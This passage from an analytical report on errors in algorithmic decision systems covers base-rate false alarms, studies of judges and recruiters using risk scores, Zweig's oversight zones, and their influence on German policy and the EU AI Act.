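The rarer the thing a system looks for, the worse this problem becomes. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 are planning an attack, and a test catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It finds 99 of the attackers, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, fewer than one in a hundred are planning an attack.

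The test itself is excellent. If 100,000 of the million people had the property, the same test would produce 99,000 hits and 9,000 false alarms, and about 92 per cent of its flags would be correct. With only 100 real cases, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 before hits equalled false alarms. Care at the later stages of development cannot change this, so somebody has to do the calculation before deciding to build the system.

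SKYNET, the American programme that searched phone data for terrorist couriers, had a far lower false alarm rate than the invented test. According to Zweig, it would still have flagged 4,400 innocent people to identify half of the supposed terrorists. Because the programme drew on the data of about 55 million phone users in Pakistan, that is an error rate of 0.008 per cent. A manager who saw only that percentage would probably think the system nearly perfect.

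SKYNET's highest-ranked person was Ahmad Zaidan, a prominent Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed al-Qaeda leaders. He denied belonging to the group. The software used only phone data, and a reporter who travels to meet extremists can produce much the same data as a courier.

Whether people should tolerate so many false alarms depends on what each one leads to. Christian Djeffal, a professor of law and technology in Munich, told the Science Media Center that German tax offices already use software to pick out returns for checking, and that customs uses similar systems to decide where to send its staff. A false alarm there may take up an hour of an official's time and annoy a taxpayer, but the same number of false alarms would be intolerable if each one led to an arrest. Mistakes in tax returns are also much more common than terrorism, so a larger share of the flags will be right.

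### Human judges and what they do with a score

Errors in software are not a reason to avoid using it unless people would do better. As an example of human failings, Zweig cites a 2011 study by Danziger and colleagues of about 1,100 parole rulings in Israel. The judges granted roughly 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The share returned to about 65 per cent after they had taken a break and eaten.

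The study is less conclusive than these figures suggest. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeed less often at any time of day. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect persisted when they took this into account.

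Andreas Glöckner also pointed out in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer than refusals, so a sensible judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will produce some of the same pattern without being tired or hungry. His simulations suggested that the original study had overestimated the effect. The study of parole judges is therefore weak evidence that people are irrational. The field experiment with German and Turkish names on CVs is better evidence of human bias, because the researchers decided which name went on which application.

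Courts and firms usually give an algorithm's score to a person rather than let the algorithm decide, so it matters whether that person decides better with the score. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk assessment tool's output in randomly chosen cases. The tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool would have made the decisions worse.

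This is some of the most direct evidence available, because it concerns real defendants and chance alone decided when the judge saw the score. But it comes from a single county with its own tool and habits. A judge who learns little from one score might learn more from a better one, or follow a bad one too readily.

An experiment on hiring shows how readily people can follow biased AI recommendations. In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants for interviews, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white applicants equally often when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, they followed them about 90 per cent of the time. This was an online study and the participants had no vacancy to fill, so working recruiters might be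 more careful, or less careful if they had to review several hundred applications to a tight deadline.

### Why the known cases cannot give a frequency

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an error can happen in practice. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS also give error rates, but only for one county over a fixed period. Nobody can extend those rates to hiring software in Stuttgart, or even to COMPAS in another state with different policing and base rates.

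A further obstacle is that counting the known cases would mostly measure how easily outsiders can obtain records. ProPublica could count errors because Florida's public records laws gave its reporters access to the scores and the court files. SKYNET became public through leaked intelligence documents. A private firm that ranks job applicants normally publishes neither its scores nor what happened to the people it rejected, and journalists have little chance of obtaining either.

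## How the report was used in accountability work and German policy debates

Inspectors can use the stage model to decide where to look for errors in an ADM system, but no authority has the staff to examine every stage of every system in Germany. Authorities therefore need a way to decide which systems to watch closely. Zweig's Algorithm Accountability Lab in Kaiserslautern proposed one around the time the report came out.

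### Two questions that set the depth of oversight

The lab asks how much total harm a system's wrong decisions could do, and how easily the people affected could switch to another system. A shopper who gets bad recommendations can quickly go to another online shop, but a defendant can't choose a court that uses different software.

The answers place a system in one of five zones. In the first, where little harm is possible and switching is easy, analysing the system after somebody reports a suspicion is enough. In the second, the lab wants constant monitoring, for example for unlawful discrimination. In the third, experts should also examine the design. In the fourth, operators should use only systems whose decisions people can follow, which the lab calls a very strong restriction. The fifth is for decisions that people shouldn't hand to an ADM system.

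Vieth and Wagner had already ranked systems by what was at stake, using seven criteria. The lab's two questions are quicker to answer, and the lab attached a form of inspection to each zone. But a single figure for total harm doesn't show how much each person loses. If one system wrongly costs a million people one euro each and another costs 20 people 50,000 euros each, the total harm is a million euros in both cases, yet most people would surely want a stricter check on the second.

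Switching to another firm may also not help a rejected applicant, because if that firm uses the same software, she will probably encounter the same error.

### An exercise for the Bundestag

In 2018 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a commission of inquiry on artificial intelligence. Its members were politicians and outside experts, and Zweig was one of the experts. She explained the lab's scheme in a handout for the commission and listed "Wo Maschinen irren können" first under further reading.

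The handout also contains an exercise in which Zweig imagines that a biologist has found two hormones, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin", that largely predict who becomes a criminal. A chart shows the levels of both in convicted criminals and in innocent citizens, and the reader draws a straight line that separates the two groups as well as possible. The reader then gets the values of a Frau Müller and checks which side of the line she is on. The support vector machine, a common machine learning method, separates groups in a similar way.

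No straight line separates the groups perfectly. At least three lines tie for the fewest errors, each misclassifying four people. A data scientist who only counts errors has no reason to prefer any of them, even if Frau Müller is on the criminal side of one and the innocent side of another.

Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. Zweig contrasts him with Dick Cheney, the former American vice-president, who in her account took roughly the opposite view. Suppose one dividing line wrongly classifies two innocent people as criminals and misses two criminals, while another wrongly classifies no innocent people but misses eight criminals. The first line is better on a plain count, with four errors against eight. If one wrongly accused person counts as much as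 ten missed criminals, the first line has a weighted total of 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 and the second only 8.

Zweig then asks whether readers would change their ratio if the criminals were terrorists. The algorithm stays the same in both cases. Somebody has to choose the ratio, and programming skill does not give anyone a better claim to choose it. In practice, a data scientist may set it by leaving a setting at its default value. A parliament could set the ratio beforehand, but only if its members know there is a choice to make.

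The handout is evidence that Zweig recommended the report to the commission, but it does not show that the commission drew on the report for its own final report of October 2020. Similar ideas in the final report would not show this either, because Zweig could have contributed them in person.

### Who cited the report and who borrowed from it

Some authors built on the report, while others cited it in passing. *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (Krafft and Zweig 2018), a chapter on how society can test ADM systems, cites it once, for the remark that signs of errors in such systems are increasing. Zweig is citing her own work here, and the chapter's argument does not depend on the citation.

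*Damit Maschinen den Menschen dienen* (Krüger and Lischka 2018), the foundation's survey of possible remedies, borrows much more from the report. It quotes the report's definition of algorithms as "tools of computer science for solving mathematical problems automatically" and adopts its list of the phases in which errors arise. The list has six steps, which largely match the eight phases described earlier.

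Krüger and Lischka turn this list into a guide for auditors. Checking every phase requires access to all the components, and they consider such an audit possible for fairly simple systems, such as American systems that forecast reoffending or a Polish one that sorted unemployed people into groups. For software with many interacting parts, they recommend comparing inputs with outputs. The report clearly shaped this part of their paper. But Lischka, a foundation employee, co-wrote the report and was developing his own work further, so the paper is little evidence of the report's reach.

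Rohde, who also worked for the foundation, used the report to decide what kind of rules to write. She proposed quality criteria for the whole process, addressed to everyone who shapes it, because a code for one profession would miss most of the people responsible. FAT/ML, a group of researchers concerned with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, had addressed its principles to developers and product designers. Citing Zweig, Rohde objected that this left out clients, politicians, public institutions and the people who put a system into operation.

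Later in 2018 the foundation and iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, published the Algo.Rules, nine rules for designing algorithmic systems. About 500 people took part in drafting them. The second rule requires that a person or organisation always be responsible for a system's effects, and forbids shifting this responsibility onto the software, its users or the people it affects. This rule fits the report's argument well, but the clearest documented influence comes from a risk matrix that Krafft and Zweig published in 2019. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, a 2020 guide for developers and their managers, bases its test of how thoroughly to apply the rules on that matrix.

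The guide breaks the lab's two questions into smaller ones. Developers should ask how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how likely it is and whether society as a whole is at risk. They should also ask whether a human checks the output, whether people can avoid the system without being disadvantaged, and whether anyone can reverse a decision. Separating severity from the number of people affected makes it possible to tell the two million-euro cases apart.

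In December 2020 the Bertelsmann Stiftung followed this with its guide for public authorities, which divides the work into planning, development and use and assigns the eleven roles mentioned earlier. One of its examples is an Austrian system for estimating job-seekers' chances on the labour market. The Austrian employment service coordinated the project, the company Synthesis Forschung developed the statistical model, IBM installed it, regional offices were to introduce it and advisers were to work with the results. The example illustrates chained responsibilities well because it identifies who was responsible for each step. The system could have affected about 1.2 million job-seekers a year, but the employment service halted it in August 2020 after criticism. The guide's approach is similar to the report's, but its reading list does not include the report, so it may not have borrowed the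 approach from there.

Adensamer and colleagues are a more independent source, since they worked with the Vienna Chamber of Labour and not with the foundation. They cite the report partly to criticise it and similar works for neglecting hierarchy inside organisations. They also thought existing practical guides treated responsibility only in passing, so they developed a digital tool called VerA. An organisation enters who does each task, who is responsible for each kind of failure and who has the power to change things. VerA then shows mismatches, such as a person who is responsible for data protection complaints but can't correct the data.

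Adensamer and colleagues invented an example in which a recruitment agency discovers that nobody is in charge of such complaints, and that one of its owners is due to evaluate a system whose data she manages. The pandemic forced the researchers to postpone their tests in real organisations, so the example illustrates how the tool works without testing its effectiveness.

### Similar ideas without a documented debt

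Kolleck and Orwat wrote *Mögliche Diskriminierung durch algorithmische Entscheidungssysteme und maschinelles Lernen* (2020) for the office that advises the Bundestag on technology. They cite Zweig and Krafft and mention the foundation's project on the ethics of algorithms. These references link their paper to Zweig and the foundation, but not to the report itself.

In their summary for parliament, they also misread ProPublica's figures on COMPAS, making the same mistake that appears in the Science Media Center's briefing for journalists.

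*Wegweiser Digitale Debatten*, a guide by Kalogeropoulos, Lammers and colleagues for the federal family ministry, comes closest to the report in content. It follows a hiring system from the first instructions to the final decision and describes eight sources of error, including vague goals, biased data and misread results. It also notes that a firm may have to choose between hiring fewer unsuitable people and rejecting fewer suitable ones. Michael Puntschuh, who co-wrote the ministry's guide, also co-wrote the foundation's guide for public authorities, so the ideas could easily have reached the ministry's guide through him. But a shared author and a similar list are weaker evidence of influence than a citation, especially as many people were making these points by then.

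### Disclosure, ethics codes, duties or bans

Politicians including Heiko Maas, then federal justice minister, and Malu Dreyer, premier of Rhineland-Palatinate, called for more transparency. Krafft and Zweig shared the aim but thought that publishing the code was often unnecessary and could do damage. For example, after Google's founders published their PageRank method for ordering search results in 1998, website owners bought links and set up networks of pages to raise their rankings.

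They recommend black-box analysis instead, in which researchers study how a system's outputs relate to its inputs without seeing the code. Using ProPublica's data, they confirmed the COMPAS developer's claim that the software ranks about 70 per cent of pairs correctly. But only 20 per cent of the people it classed as high-risk for serious offences went on to commit one.

An example from Krafft and Zweig shows how both figures can be true. Of 100 people, 10 reoffend, and the software ranks them 4th, 5th, 19th, 20th, 21st, 35th, 36th, 59th, 60th and 66th for risk. There are 900 ways to pair a reoffender with someone who does not reoffend, and the software ranks the reoffender higher in 630 of these pairs, or 70 per cent. But only two of the ten people ranked highest reoffend.

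This kind of analysis requires access to data. For the 2017 federal election, more than 4,000 volunteers let the lab collect their Google results for 16 politicians and parties. Krafft and Zweig found that two volunteers' results for the same politician differed by only one or two links on average, so Google was personalising these searches very little. However, the volunteers were not a representative sample. Krüger and Lischka concluded from such difficulties that operators in some fields should be legally required to make research possible.

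Supporters of professional ethics hope to reach the people who build the systems, and point to doctors' Hippocratic oath and journalists' press code. Krüger and Lischka see some promise in a code that would commit developers to enabling public debate about their systems. They doubt that the medical model transfers easily, because data scientists have no standard training and many come from the natural sciences. Developers also aren't the only people who choose a system's goals. Rohde adds that a list of "shoulds" without penalties gives a firm under commercial pressure little reason to comply.

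Krüger and Lischka want to require the organisations that commission and run algorithmic systems to record whose interests a system serves, assess its effects in advance and inform the people affected. They also discuss a state agency for algorithmic systems. The American lawyer Andrew Tutt goes further and wants an authority to approve certain algorithms before they go on sale. Kolleck and Orwat list lawsuits by associations as an option, which would help because people often can't tell that software has treated them unequally.

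Rohde noticed that none of the three international catalogues she examined considered a ban. She wanted a categorical ban to be possible where a system threatens human rights or a society's moral values. She did not consider fairness a sufficient test, because a system can treat everyone equally and still violate everyone's rights. But a ban also means giving up a system's benefits. Krüger and Lischka point out, for example, that software can consistently ignore an applicant's foreign-sounding name, which human recruiters often fail to do.

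If the report is right about where errors come from, duties governing how organisations design and use these systems are the strongest candidate for the main remedy. Unlike an ethics code for programmers, they can apply to the managers who define a "good employee" or set an impossible workload. Disclosure is still necessary because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether an organisation has met its duties.

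### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties and a few bans. The Act is a useful comparison with the report, though the report has no documented influence on it. The Act divides most duties between "providers", who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work.

Hiring software counts as high-risk under the Act. Its provider must manage the risks, check the training data for bias, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The firm that deploys it must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also tell its workers before using the system on them.

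Zweig's chain is longer than the Act's because it starts with the researchers and programmers who developed the general method. The Act's simpler division makes it easier to find someone to hold liable. The Act also covers one problem from the stage model, the use of a system for a new purpose. A deployer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. But the Act leaves firms to decide much of how responsibility is divided between the board, the head of personnel and the recruiter, a gap that Adensamer and colleagues wanted to close.

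Applicants will have to wait for this protection because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026).

### Can anyone justify a machine's decision?

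Most of these remedies assume that a system could decide properly if everyone did their job. Zweig later took up the more basic question of whether a machine's decision can be justified at all, in her 2023 book *Die KI war's!* ("It was the AI!") and again in a January 2026 interview.

In 2018, Krafft and Zweig distinguished between algorithmic decisions that can be checked against an outcome and those that can't, which helps explain the difficulty. Researchers can compare a forecast of reoffending with what the person later did, at least as far as the records go, and a history of accurate forecasts is a reason to trust the system. No such history exists for a news feed, because there is no agreed right answer about which story is most relevant.

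Even if a system has a good record, that may not justify its decision about one person. A rejected job applicant's score describes earlier employees with her characteristics, so it gives her no reason that concerns her own abilities. Krüger and Lischka favour explanations of what would have changed the result, such as the income a loan applicant would have needed. Such an explanation helps the applicant spot a wrong entry or plan ahead, but it doesn't show that the bank was right to require that income.

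A recruiter can at least say "you have never led a team", and the applicant can answer that she has. Some people invent their reasons afterwards to cover a prejudice. But if a decision about a person requires a reason that she can dispute, a statistical score alone isn't enough, however carefully people worked at every stage.
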